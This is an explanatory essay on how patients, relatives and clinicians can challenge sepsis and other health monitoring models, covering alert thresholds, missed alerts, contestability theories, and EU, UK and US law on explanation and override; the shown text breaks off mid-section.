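# How patients and clinicians can challenge automated health monitoring

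## What a monitoring model decides and what it means to challenge it

A monitoring model is software that repeatedly estimates a patient's risk from incoming data and decides whether to notify someone. Hospitals use these models to find patients who are getting worse, and psychiatric wards and home-care services use them to monitor people whom nurses can't watch all day. Many are designed to detect sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection in which organs begin to fail. The models sometimes alert staff to patients who turn out to be well and miss others who turn out to be ill. Sometimes a patient, a relative or a nurse notices the mistake first. That person's options for challenging it depend on which of several parts of the system they dispute.

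### From the health record to the bedside

The sepsis model made by Epic Systems, an American maker of electronic health records, is a useful example because so many hospitals use it. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that, by Epic's own count, 731 hospitals used version 2 in August 2025. The model relies on data that somebody has measured and entered. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* lists age, diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs, nurses' assessments and medication among the inputs. Every 15 minutes, the software uses the current record to calculate a score from 0 to 100. A higher score means a higher risk, but *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) points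 out that the score is not a probability, so a score of 25 does not mean a 25% chance of sepsis.

The *threshold* is the score at which the model raises an alert. Epic recommended 25 for a first evaluation, and each health system then picks its own. The *alert* is the notification that appears when the score crosses the threshold. It usually triggers a protocol, such as looking at the patient, repeating a blood test or considering antibiotics. What happens next depends a good deal on who receives the alert (a nurse, a physician or a rapid response team), but the studies reviewed in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical Data* address this inconsistently.

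A *silence* is the absence of an alert. The model may have scored the risk as low, data may have been missing, or the notification may have failed, and all three look the same at the bedside.

Some monitoring systems delay alerts by design. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) describes TREWS, a sepsis system that a 285-bed American hospital adopted in 2017. After hearing from clinicians, the developers held back each alert until the patient's record contained a sign of organ dysfunction. Clinicians could then check the alert against something visible in the patient. However, the change also made alerts come later, and patients had no say in it.

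### Sensitivity and precision

Suppose that a hospital monitors 1,000 patients, of whom 50 develop sepsis. The figures are invented.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 30 | 170 | 200 |
| Silence | 20 | 780 | 800 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of patients with the condition for whom the model raised an alert, here 30 out of 50, or 60%. *Precision*, which medical papers usually call positive predictive value, is the share of alerts that concern a patient who has the condition, here 30 out of 200, or 15%. If the hospital lowers the threshold, the model might catch 40 of the 50 patients but raise 400 alerts. Sensitivity would then rise to 80% and precision would fall to 10%. Somebody has to judge whether catching ten more patients justifies 190 more false alerts, because statistics alone can't settle that.

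Real figures are close to these. Wong and colleagues studied 227,091 hospital encounters at four American health systems and calculated the threshold each system would need to catch 60% of sepsis patients. It was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare, and precision across the four systems ranged from 13% to 26%. Each system had tuned the model to its own past patients, so the scores are not on the same scale. Still, with these thresholds, a score of 20 would trigger an alert at Michigan but not at Emory.

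Precision also depends on what one counts. Tuttle and colleagues analysed 31,951 hospitalisations in a Massachusetts network where Epic's model was running without showing its scores to staff. Counting each patient once, by the highest relevant score, they found a precision of 14.5%, or about six false alerts for every true one. When they instead checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours of a score of 25 or more, precision dropped to about 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one. The study covers one network and the version of the model without local tuning, so the exact values may differ elsewhere. But a manager who quotes the first number and a nurse who complains of something like the second can both be right about the same software, and they won't resolve a dispute over its accuracy until they notice that they are counting differently.

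### Why monitoring differs from a single decision

Most writing on contestability is written with decisions like a diagnosis or an insurer's refusal to pay for treatment in mind. These decisions happen at a particular moment, and somebody tells the person concerned the result, which they can then take home and think about.

Monitoring models score the same patient repeatedly. In the study by Wong and colleagues, the median patient received between 11 and 93 predictions, depending on the health system. A score may change within 15 minutes of a doctor disputing it. Someone who objects may also have to do so repeatedly. Before TREWS, the hospital that Henry and colleagues studied had a simpler rule-based sepsis alert. One physician complained that it kept prompting for the same blood test whenever anyone opened the chart, even after a clinician had recorded that the patient did not have sepsis.

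One alert can also affect later ones. Many hospitals mute alerts for some hours after a false one. Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute after every alert and measured how well the scores separated patients who would develop sepsis from those who would not, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The mute lowered the result from 0.62 to 0.53. They think this is probably because patients who go on to develop sepsis often set off a false alert early, and the mute then hides the true one. So a successful objection to one alert can cause a later, true alert to be missed, a risk that a successful appeal against an insurer does not carry.

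The time to object is short. Among patients whose sepsis the model detected, the median time between the alert and the onset of sepsis ranged from 1.9 hours at Emory to 10.3 hours at Oregon Health & Science University. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research that associates each hour of delayed treatment with a 4% increase in mortality. An appeals panel that meets weekly is too slow to help these patients, though it may help later ones.

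The most important difference from a decision such as a loan refusal is that nobody is notified when a monitoring model scores a patient below the threshold. Kluttz, Kohli and Mulligan note in *Shaping Our Tools* that American law requires lenders to give rejected applicants the key reasons. When a model passes over a patient, there is no letter or entry that a relative could ask about, and usually nobody knows it has happened, even if it has happened many times.

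For the same reason, a threshold that triggers too many alerts is easier to notice than one that triggers too few. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), which describes a tool that checks clinicians' work at the primary-care provider Penda, reports that excessive triggering becomes apparent at once. Too few alerts just leave the ward quiet, so someone has to look for the missed cases. For *Impact of revised criteria set on electronic early-warning infection alerts* (Michaels, Stanaj and colleagues, 2024), clinicians read the charts of maternity patients with a recorded sepsis diagnosis to see whether the condition had begun without an alert.

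Published sensitivity figures also understate how many patients a model misses. The Epic model gives no usable score in the first hour unless a blood count has come back, so Wong and colleagues left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis within that hour and had no count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis encounters at Michigan. Counting them as patients the model failed to flag would lower a sensitivity of 60% to about 42%, though whether to do so is arguable, since staff may have recognised many of them on arrival. The researchers also identified sepsis partly by the cultures and antibiotics that doctors ordered, so a patient whom both the model and the doctors missed does not appear in the figures. What counts as a miss also depends on the definition used. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* counts a low score as an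 error only in the last 12 hours before a patient deteriorates, not 12 to 24 hours before.

### Rival definitions of contestability

Philosophers, lawyers and designers have all defined contestability, and they had different people in view. Ploug and Holm (2020), in *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics*, start from the patient. They argue that a bare right to say "I disagree" is empty, and that a patient needs enough information to contest a diagnosis effectively on any of four grounds:

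1. the system's use of personal data, which may be sensitive, outdated or wrong;
2. bias, for instance from the data on which developers trained the model;
3. performance, meaning how often the model errs and what else the diagnosis might have been;
4. the division of labour between the system and the staff.

In a later chapter, *Right to Contest AI Diagnostics* (2021), they keep the four grounds and derive 14 information requirements from them.

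Ploug and Holm's grounds for a challenge apply fairly easily to alerts, but they are harder to apply when the model issues no alert. They hold that clinicians must tell the patient whenever they have used advice from an AI system, but the absence of an alert does not look like advice to anyone. There is also no diagnosis to question. Their fourth ground comes closest to applying, because a patient could object that nurses have cut back their own checks in reliance on the model. But the patient would first have to know that the nurses had done so.

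Kluttz and colleagues want contestability built into the tool, so that professionals can question its outputs, correct it and shape it as they work. They contrast this with explanations that leave all challenge to appeals and other outside procedures. They also propose that professionals in the place of use should decide the thresholds, which should stay visible to those who use the system. In monitoring, lowering a threshold would produce alerts for some patients the model would otherwise pass over. Control over thresholds is less help to an individual patient whom the model is passing over now, and the proposals give little attention to patients and relatives, who never use the tool themselves.

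*CHORAL* (2026) asked clinicians to compare two systems that interpret data patients record themselves, and to rate how well each helped them find grounds for challenging its judgement. The system with several cooperating AI agents scored 5.07 on average, and the single-agent system scored 4.45. These ratings don't measure whether anyone would have to answer a clinician's objection.

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, define contestability most narrowly, as the provision of information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that a decision about them be revoked. Here "revoked" also covers review, correction and a rerun, and the information need only show a serious possibility of error, which is enough to start a review. They assume a layperson, an unfavourable decision and, for simplicity, full automation. They focus on counterfactual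 explanations, which state how the output would change if the inputs were different. In one of their invented examples, a vegan patient learns that a hospital's model would not have rated him at high risk of chronic fatigue if he ate meat. The rating presumably reflects a link between vegan diets and low iron. But he has thalassaemia, which tends to cause too much iron, so he can argue that the pattern does not hold for him.

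A clinician could dispute a sepsis alert in this way. The definition works badly for silences, when the model raises no alert, because people cannot demand that a decision be revoked if they do not know it was made. Yet silences fit the assumption of full automation better than alerts do, because a clinician evaluates an alert before acting on it, while nobody evaluates a silence. Huang and Grote also set aside objections to using a model on a whole population. They classify these as "justification", because experts must supply the evidence, which differs from what one person needs to dispute one result. The distinction is sound, but in monitoring it would exclude a patient who objects to being monitored by the software rather than to any particular score.

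*Two Means to an End Goal* (Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues, 2025) takes a broader view of who can challenge an algorithmic decision. Its working definition includes operators, the people subject to decisions and third parties. Drawing on interviews with 14 experts on AI regulation and design, it distinguishes court from non-court channels and individual from collective action. A daughter at her father's bedside is a third party, and she may be the only person in the room who knows that he is not usually this confused.

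In health monitoring, contestation means disputing what a model did or failed to do, in a way that obliges someone who can change the outcome to respond. Without that obligation, the right to contest would be a formality, so a help desk that can only log the call is not enough. The definition also covers cases where the model should have raised an alert but didn't.

### What contesting is not

Refusing monitoring is different from challenging it, because a patient can refuse without claiming that the model is wrong. Yu (2026) writes in *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* that "consent is not contestability", and adds that a right to refuse is meaningful only where a clinically reasonable alternative exists. A ward with few night nurses may not be able to offer one.

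An *override* is an action that goes against an alert or the protocol attached to it. The physicians whom Henry and colleagues interviewed said they would follow their own judgement when they disagreed with TREWS. An override may be all the patient needs, but it doesn't change the model or require anyone to reply. A *dismissal* is a clinician's recorded judgement that an alert is wrong for a particular patient. It counts as contestation only if the record reaches someone who must act on it.

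A complaint is usually about how staff treated someone. It is often made after discharge, and can end in a sincere apology without any change to the threshold. Huang and Grote use "recourse" to mean advice on how to get a better result next time, such as telling a rejected job applicant to do another internship. Such advice presupposes that the original decision was sound. Recourse has almost no place in acute monitoring, because a patient cannot simply decide to have a lower heart rate by the next score.

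People can contest an alert, the absence of an alert, or the monitoring itself. An alert occurs at a recorded time, and the dispute is about whether this patient has the condition and whether staff should do what the protocol calls for. When there is no alert, someone must first suspect that the model has missed the patient, and the grounds have to come from outside the software, such as a change in colour, a mother's alarm or a nurse's unease. A challenge to the monitoring itself is about whether the model should monitor this patient or ward at all, which data and threshold it should use, and whose attention it should replace.

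## Establishing who has a right to challenge

Legislators in the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States did not write any of their main statutes with monitoring models in mind, so a patient or nurse who wants to compel an answer has to rely on data protection, product safety or discrimination law. These laws put duties on different bodies (the hospital, the software's maker, a regulator), and most of them are better suited to challenging an alert than the absence of one.

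### Automated decisions under European data protection law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, gives people a right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" that affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. A patient therefore has to establish that there was a decision, that no human had a real part in it, and that it had such an effect. The article has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that EU or national law authorises. Article 22(4) narrows these exceptions for decisions based on health data. A hospital then needs either the patient's explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest, and it needs safeguards in both cases.

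A patient who meets these conditions can normally demand human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. If the hospital relies on an authorising law, that law has to provide the safeguards. The patient addresses the demand to the *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. This is usually the hospital or home-care provider, not the software company. If the controller refuses, the patient can complain to the national data protection authority or go to court. Article 22 gives clinicians no rights of their own, because it protects the person whose data the software processes.

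The rights are weaker than they sound. Van Kolfschooten (2024) points out in *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right* that the hospital is not obliged to act on the view a patient expresses, and might even decide a patient's challenge automatically. The right to human intervention also arises only at the final stage, when a delayed diagnosis may already have harmed the patient.

In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the EU gave its first interpretation of Article 22, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. Lenders decide whether to grant a loan, but the Court held that SCHUFA's calculation of the score was itself an automated decision where the lender draws strongly on it. It noted that a low score led the bank to refuse the loan in almost all cases. On a narrower reading, a person could have had nobody to challenge about a score that effectively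 decided the outcome.

Van Kolfschooten applies the SCHUFA ruling to medicine. She argues that a system's advice can count as a decision even when a health professional makes the final choice, and that courts should interpret Article 22 in light of patients' autonomy, physical integrity and control over medical data. She proposes a conditional right rather than a ban on automated decisions, and whether a professional's involvement was meaningful would probably have to be settled case by case. A hospital could reasonably contest her argument, since it is a scholar's proposal and SCHUFA was about credit.

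### The nurse who must follow the protocol

Suppose a protocol requires a nurse to take blood and begin a sepsis assessment after every alert. It may seem that the software has made the decision and the nurse only carries it out.

This argument has legal support. European data protection authorities hold that human involvement must be meaningful, which requires a competent person who can change the decision. A nurse without discretion fails that test, however skilled she is. SCHUFA also supports the argument, because an alert that staff almost always follow resembles a credit score that banks almost always follow. The hospital's records could provide evidence by showing how often nurses depart from the protocol. Their involvement would be hard to call meaningful if they did so after 3 of 1,000 alerts, but the argument would fail if the figure were 400.

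But the argument shows only that the alert determined the blood test and assessment, and the patient must still show that these affect him significantly. A physician normally decides whether to give antibiotics and can disagree with the alert. The argument is strongest when the protocol itself imposes the serious consequence, as on a psychiatric ward where an alert might oblige staff to put a patient under constant observation.

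A harder case is the nurse who is allowed to depart from the protocol but never does. Van Kolfschooten cites research in which radiologists at every level of experience were prone to *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a system's output, or rely on the absence of one, despite other available evidence. She asks whether such involvement is meaningful, but also accepts that professionals do not necessarily follow the software blindly. A general finding about radiologists would probably not persuade a court that a particular nurse had stopped making decisions, though records from that nurse's ward might.

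Hospitals can defeat a patient's legal claim to an explanation by giving staff real discretion. *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* (Ankolekar, 2026) calls this a paradox, because human oversight meant to protect patients may reduce their claim. Giving staff this discretion may still be better for an acutely ill patient, because a nurse who can dismiss an alert helps within minutes, while a data protection authority will take months.

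### Whether a silence is a decision

A claim that the system failed to raise an alert easily meets the second condition of Article 22, since nobody reviews a score that stays below the threshold. It can also meet the third if treatment came late. The first condition, that there must be a decision, is harder to meet.

Arguably, there is a decision even when a monitoring system produces no alert, because the same calculation produces an alert at one value and nothing at another. In SCHUFA, the Court treated a probability value as a decision and gave the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of the wider concept of a decision. A low risk score is rather like a refusal of nursing attention.

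However, the bank in SCHUFA received the score and acted on it, whereas on a ward nobody receives the low score and staff remain free to examine the patient. The hospital could argue that the software only failed to offer extra help, and that the clinicians made any decision not to treat.

I would expect the outcome to turn on whether staff relied on the silence.

 

Van Kolfschooten describes a study of mammogram readers who took the lack of a computer prompt as reassurance that an ambiguous image needed no further examination. The comparison with SCHUFA is fair if there is evidence that the low score affected the patient's care, and weak otherwise. A hospital might have cut its observation rounds after installing the model, for example, or its nurses might have treated the absence of alerts as a good sign.

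Whether a patient can challenge a missing alert also depends on why it was missing. A low score is the cause most likely to count as a decision. If data were missing, the model may not have calculated a score, as happens with the Epic model when a newly admitted patient has no blood count. The patient then has no score to contest, although the hospital did choose software with that gap. If the notification failed, the model had correctly triggered an alert, and the patient's complaint is about a technical fault.

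A court might also hesitate to treat every low score as a decision under Article 22, because models score each patient repeatedly and the hospital would need explicit consent or a suitable law for all of those scores. The SCHUFA ruling does not settle the point, so in late 2026 the claim that a model makes a decision when it raises no alert is arguable and untested.

### Override and explanation under the AI Act

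The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts most of its duties on "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two routes into that category. A system is high-risk under Annex I if it is, or is a safety component of, a regulated product that needs a third-party conformity assessment. It is high-risk under Annex III if its use is listed there. Most ward monitoring models that qualify as medical devices would be high-risk under Annex I. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that certain low-risk devices that manufacturers may certify themselves could fall outside the Annex I route.

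Article 14 matters most to clinicians. Makers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits and stay alert to automation bias, and can disregard, override or reverse an output or stop the system. Article 26 obliges the *deployer*, here the hospital, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A nurse would therefore need the hospital to give her the authority to override an output, and the maker to provide a control that works. But Article 14 is a design duty and gives her no personal right to have a threshold changed. It also helps little when the system fails to raise an alert, since overriding it then just means examining the patient anyway.

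Once these duties apply, a hospital that forbids nurses to depart from an alert would undermine any defence under the GDPR that relies on human involvement. The ban would also raise doubts about whether the hospital's overseers have the authority that Article 26 requires.

Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, patients can ask a deployer, such as a hospital, to explain a significant decision that adversely affected them and that it based on a high-risk AI system's output. The hospital must clearly and meaningfully explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but Article 86 does not oblige it to reconsider.

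Commentators disagree about how far this right extends to medicine. Ankolekar describes it as covering high-risk systems generally and adds that many medical AI systems will be high-risk, while Van Kolfschooten writes that it excludes AI medical devices. The text in the European Commission's *Article 86* matches neither account exactly, because it covers only systems listed in Annex III. It therefore leaves out an inpatient sepsis model that is high-risk solely because it is a medical device, but does not exclude a medical device that also appears in Annex III.

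Emergency triage is the clearest overlap. Annex III lists systems that triage emergency patients, and Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026) reports that, under the Commission's draft, a triage tool that is also a medical device must satisfy both sets of rules. Article 86 could therefore cover a patient whom such a tool placed low in the queue, but not the same patient's later monitoring by a sepsis model on a ward.

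Some home monitoring might also qualify. The draft guidelines count heartbeats and electrocardiograms as biometric data, and they list as high-risk a system that infers health data from patients' gait and sorts the patients by stage of disease. A wearable that sorts heart failure patients in a similar way could fall under Annex III. However, the guidelines are not binding, and the Commission was consulting on the draft until 23 July 2026.

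Article 86 also applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, interprets this to mean that the explanation available under the GDPR takes precedence.

### Which duties apply when

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems. The dates below come from the text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same two dates for high-risk systems.

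| Duty | Systems | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Override and oversight (Articles 14 and 26) | Annex III uses, such as emergency triage | 2 December 2027 |
| Override and oversight (Articles 14 and 26) | Medical devices that are high-risk under Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| Explanation (Article 86) | Annex III uses only | 2 August 2026, but see below |
| Compliance for older systems intended for public authorities | High-risk systems | 2 August 2030 |

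The Omnibus postponed the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk, but not Article 86, which is in a different chapter. A patient who asks for an explanation in October 2026 is therefore relying on a right that formally applies, but the rule classifying the systems it covers does not yet apply. A hospital would have good grounds to refuse until December 2027.

If a high-risk system is already on the market or in service when the EU AI Act's duties begin, the Act generally applies only if the system's design later changes significantly. This exemption ends in 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, but a private hospital that keeps an old model unchanged could remain exempt indefinitely.

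The Omnibus lets the Commission limit some duties for medical devices, including those in Article 14, where product law already gives equivalent protection. The Commission must specify the details by 2 August 2027. It cannot limit Article 26 in this way. According to LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025), the Commission went further in a separate proposal in December 2025, which would move medical devices to Section B of Annex I, where most of the Act does not apply directly. Taylor Wessing reports that the Omnibus negotiators rejected a similar move in May 2026, but the December proposal belongs to a different package.

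### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 then replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. The Act relaxes the old rule by allowing most solely automated decisions if safeguards are in place. This change affects patients less because Article 22B still restricts significant decisions that use health data. These need explicit consent, or a contractual or legal basis together with a substantial public interest.

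When the safeguards apply, the patient can require the controller, such as an NHS trust, to provide information about the decision, hear representations, arrange human intervention and let the patient contest the decision. The patient must still show that the decision was significant and solely automated. Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement", and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling. Risk scores based on health data are a form of profiling, so a patient whose nurse was bound by a protocol has a slightly clearer case than under the EU text. Ministers could settle the matter either way, because they can make regulations specifying what counts as meaningful involvement.

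The 2025 Act does less to clarify the status of a missing alert. *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement* (Redrup Hill, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) describes workshops with 31 developers, clinicians, patient representatives and other experts about software that analyses samples for early signs of oesophageal cancer. Participants could not say whether the software's report was a "decision" under UK data protection law. The workshops took place before the Act, but the new articles define a *significant* decision without defining a decision. It therefore remains uncertain whether a written report is a decision, and even less certain whether a missing alert is one.

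No UK statute gives clinicians an equivalent of Article 14. An NHS safety standard, DCB0160, requires organisations that deploy health software to appoint a clinical safety officer and keep a log of hazards. A nurse can report a dangerous threshold to that officer, but the standard does not give her control over the threshold. NHS England's principles on digital monitoring are guidance and create no right of appeal.

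### The United States

American federal law gives no general right to contest an automated decision. The closest rule for hospitals is Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bars discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 rule expressly extends this ban to "patient care decision support tools", a term broad enough to cover monitoring models. Since 1 May 2025, the rule has required hospitals to make reasonable efforts to find tools that use these characteristics as inputs and to reduce the resulting risk of discrimination.

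The Epic sepsis model uses age as an input, so Section 1557 requires a hospital that runs it to look at the risk of age discrimination. Using age isn't unlawful in itself and may well improve the predictions. A patient who suspects discrimination can use the hospital's grievance procedure, if the hospital employs 15 or more people, or complain to the Office for Civil Rights at the federal health department. Section 1557 doesn't help a patient whom the model missed for some other reason.

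The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates makers of medical devices, and its rules help clinicians only indirectly. Federal law exempts some decision support software from device regulation if, among other conditions, clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they need not rely primarily on the software. Software that analyses patterns in signals from a monitor does not qualify for the exemption. The FDA's 2022 guidance listed software that raises sepsis alerts as an example of a device. The agency revised the guidance in January 2026 and became more lenient toward some software that offers a single recommendation, but the statutory conditions remain.

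The exemption encourages makers to show clinicians the grounds for an alert, which makes the alert easier to dispute. However, it does not give clinicians or patients a right to demand those grounds from the hospital, and when the model raises no alert, there is no recommendation to review.

State laws mostly address decisions outside automated health monitoring. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, requires a physician or another qualified professional to make any decision by a health insurer to deny care as medically unnecessary. It does not cover a hospital's own alerts. Texas has required providers since January 2026 to tell patients about any use of AI in their treatment, but this requirement does not give patients a way to appeal.

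Colorado came closest to giving patients a right to appeal. Its AI Act of 2024 included one for adverse decisions in areas such as health care, with human review where feasible. But it exempted some recommendations from health providers that take effect only if a clinician acts on them, as is true of many alerts. The legislature postponed the act to 30 June 2026 and continued to debate its replacement, so patients cannot safely rely on the 2024 wording.

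### One missed patient in three systems

In an invented case, a woman of 68 is recovering from bowel surgery in October 2026. At ten in the evening, her daughter tells a nurse that her mother seems confused. The model's score stays below the threshold all night. At six in the morning, the patient goes to intensive care with sepsis, and she survives with damaged kidneys.

In an EU hospital, she can ask for a copy of her personal data under Article 15 of the GDPR, and the hospital normally has a month to answer. If it stored the model's scores, she can use them to check whether the model rated her as low-risk or had no data. She can also ask how the model reached its scores. The Court of Justice held in February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, that people are entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure actually applied to their data, and that a formula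 alone is not enough. But the hospital can reply that this right applies only to automated decisions, and that it made none. She would then need evidence that staff had relied on the absence of alerts, such as a policy that reduced night rounds when the model was installed. Article 86 of the AI Act does not help, because inpatient sepsis models are not on the Annex III list.

In an English hospital, she has a similar right to her data and faces a similar argument about whether there was a decision. The statutory duty of candour gives her a better route. When an unintended incident in care appears to have caused serious harm, the hospital must tell the patient, apologise, give a truthful account and report the results of its enquiries. This duty applies whether or not a silence counts as a decision, but it depends on staff recognising the night as an incident, and an enquiry into the nurse's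 response could easily overlook the threshold. Her daughter could also have made an *escalation call*, a request for urgent review by clinicians outside the treating team, under Martha's Rule, which is an NHS programme and not a statute. This was the only one of these routes open at ten in the evening.

A patient whose sepsis went unrecognised in an American hospital that uses monitoring software can request her records under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. The hospital must usually provide them within 30 days, though it may dispute whether her records include scores that no clinician saw. A hospital that takes part in Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, must also have a grievance process. If she complains that nobody recognised her sepsis, the hospital must send her a written decision that names a contact person and gives the steps it took, the results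 and the completion date, but it does not have to change the model. If the software is a medical device that may have contributed to her injury, the hospital must also report the event to the manufacturer, or to the FDA if it does not know who the manufacturer is. If she suspects that the model misses older patients more often, she can complain under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, but one missed patient is weak evidence of that, and the hospital holds the figures for the others.

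## Giving people the information a challenge needs

In the invented case of the woman who developed sepsis after bowel surgery, the daughter knew that her mother was confused. She did not know that software was scoring her mother all night, or that the score stayed low, so she could dispute the nurse's judgement but not the score.

The information people need depends on what they can do with it and how much time they have. A nurse can examine the patient again but may have only minutes. A reviewer may have weeks, but by then the patient has recovered or died, so the reviewer has to rely on what the hospital stored.

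| | Bedside nurse | Physician | Patient or relative | Later reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Whether the model is scoring this patient now | The same, and which protocol an alert starts | That software is scoring the patient, and that no alert does not mean a nurse has checked | When scoring started, stopped or failed |
| Inputs | Each value and its time | The same, and which tests are missing | Which facts in the record the model uses | Every value as it stood at the time |
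| Score and threshold | Both numbers and the recent trend | The same | Whether the score is close to an alert | All scores, and any change of threshold |
| Weak spots | Kinds of patient the model tends to miss | Local sensitivity and precision | The commonest mistakes, in plain words | Results by patient group and model version |
| Whom to tell | The physician on call | Whoever can change the threshold | A telephone number that somebody answers at night | Who received each alert, and who runs the model |

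For a nurse, the age of the inputs may matter more than the score. A score calculated at 10 p.m. can depend on a breathing rate measured at 5 p.m. If the screen shows when each input was measured, the nurse can count the patient's breaths again, enter the new value and wait for the next score. The score is less useful to relatives, who can easily mistake it for a percentage risk.

*Patient apprehensions about the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Richardson, Smith and colleagues, 2021) reports on 15 focus groups with 87 American patients. Participants wanted to be able to dispute or correct an AI's recommendations, and disliked relying on a recommendation without evaluating the reasons for it themselves. Nearly half had worked in health care, and none reported that AI had ever affected their own care, so they were judging imagined cases. But some had found real errors in their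 own records, and one described entries about procedures that were "totally not true". Patients are well placed to catch such errors if they know that a model uses the entry.

### What a ward can tell a patient within minutes

Ploug and Holm's 14 information requirements cover data, bias, performance and the division of labour. A patient can ask about all of these at an outpatient appointment and think about the answers at home. Staff on a ward at night can supply only some of this information in time.

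Information about the data a system used is the quickest to give, if the screen lists the inputs. A nurse can read out the values, and the patient can reply that the weight is wrong or that nobody took the blood test. Patients can find specific faults like these without knowing anything about machine learning. Ploug and Holm (2025), in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, describe a patient who learns that a feature is important to the model but knows that they never had the test that supplies it.

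Staff can also answer most questions about the division of labour. As Holm (2024) words them in a presentation, two of the requirements are that the patient should know which health professionals wholly or partly made the decision and who is legally responsible for it. After an alert, a nurse can name the physician who ordered the treatment. If the model raised no alert, perhaps nobody made a decision, but the nurse can still name the person in charge of the patient's care that night.

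The hospital has to work out beforehand how often the model errs, and whether it errs more often for some groups, because nobody can do this at the bedside. It then has to put the results on a page that staff can hand over. The page should give sensitivity and precision at the hospital's own threshold, say whether they are calculated over patients or hours, and name any groups with too few patients for a reliable estimate. A nurse with this page can meet the main requirements on performance and bias in a minute or two, when an answer could otherwise take months.

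The hardest question to answer quickly is what else might be wrong. Ploug and Holm point out that most AI systems derive a classification from the data and, unlike a physician, do not compare rival diagnoses. A sepsis model estimates only the risk of sepsis, so a low score does not show whether the patient is bleeding internally. A physician needs to examine the patient to find that out.

### What clinicians did with the explanations in TREWS

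Designers can also add an explanation of why the model gave a particular score. TREWS, the sepsis system introduced earlier, had a page that listed the model's input measurements and their values and marked the most important ones with a star. To decide which measurements to star, the developers replaced each value with the population average and calculated how much the predicted risk changed.

As an invented example, suppose a patient's predicted risk is 60%. Replacing their lactate (a blood value that often rises in severe sepsis) with an average value would lower the prediction to 35%, while replacing their temperature with an average value would lower it only to 58%. Lactate would get a star and temperature probably would not. Clinicians saw the stars but not the ranking used to assign them.

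Between October 2018 and April 2019, Henry and colleagues interviewed 13 physicians and seven nurses who had used TREWS for at least six months. The clinicians had little time to explore the starred features and, contrary to the researchers' expectations, did not treat understanding the model's calculations as a main reason to use it. Most could not say how TREWS differed from the older rule-based alert, except that it considered more measurements. Some wrongly assumed that it, too, just checked values against fixed limits. One physician thought it enough to know that TREWS was a machine learning tool that "does data mining".

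Clinicians' trust in TREWS came mostly from watching how it behaved with different kinds of patient, hearing colleagues recommend it and reading about its validation. One emergency physician wanted to know whether the patients in the validation study were similar to the physician's own patients. That question is about where the model may perform poorly, and a hospital can answer it in advance. Clinicians suggested that trial evidence, or seeing a patient develop sepsis after someone had dismissed the alert, would persuade them to act before symptoms appeared.

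These findings are only a partial guide to what a challenge needs. The interviews were mainly about using TREWS, not disputing it, and took place at a single hospital where staff had accepted the system. Some of the researchers had developed it. All seven nurses worked in emergency or critical care, so none came from general wards, where a physician may be several floors away.

A nurse may well need to know the reason for an alert more than a physician does. Only clinicians with authority to place orders could place them through the TREWS page, so a nurse who agreed with an alert still had to persuade one of them. "His lactate has doubled since noon" is more persuasive on the phone than "the computer has flagged him". Someone who can't give a reason for an alert may find it just as hard to argue that it is wrong as to get anyone to act on it.

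### What an explanation can prove

A clinician who has time to study an explanation may still be unable to tell from it whether the alert was correct. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, argue that common explanation methods cannot establish this. Their argument depends on the difference between what is true of the patient and what the available data justify. They write mainly about loans and cheating in exams, but their definitions also apply to sepsis alerts.

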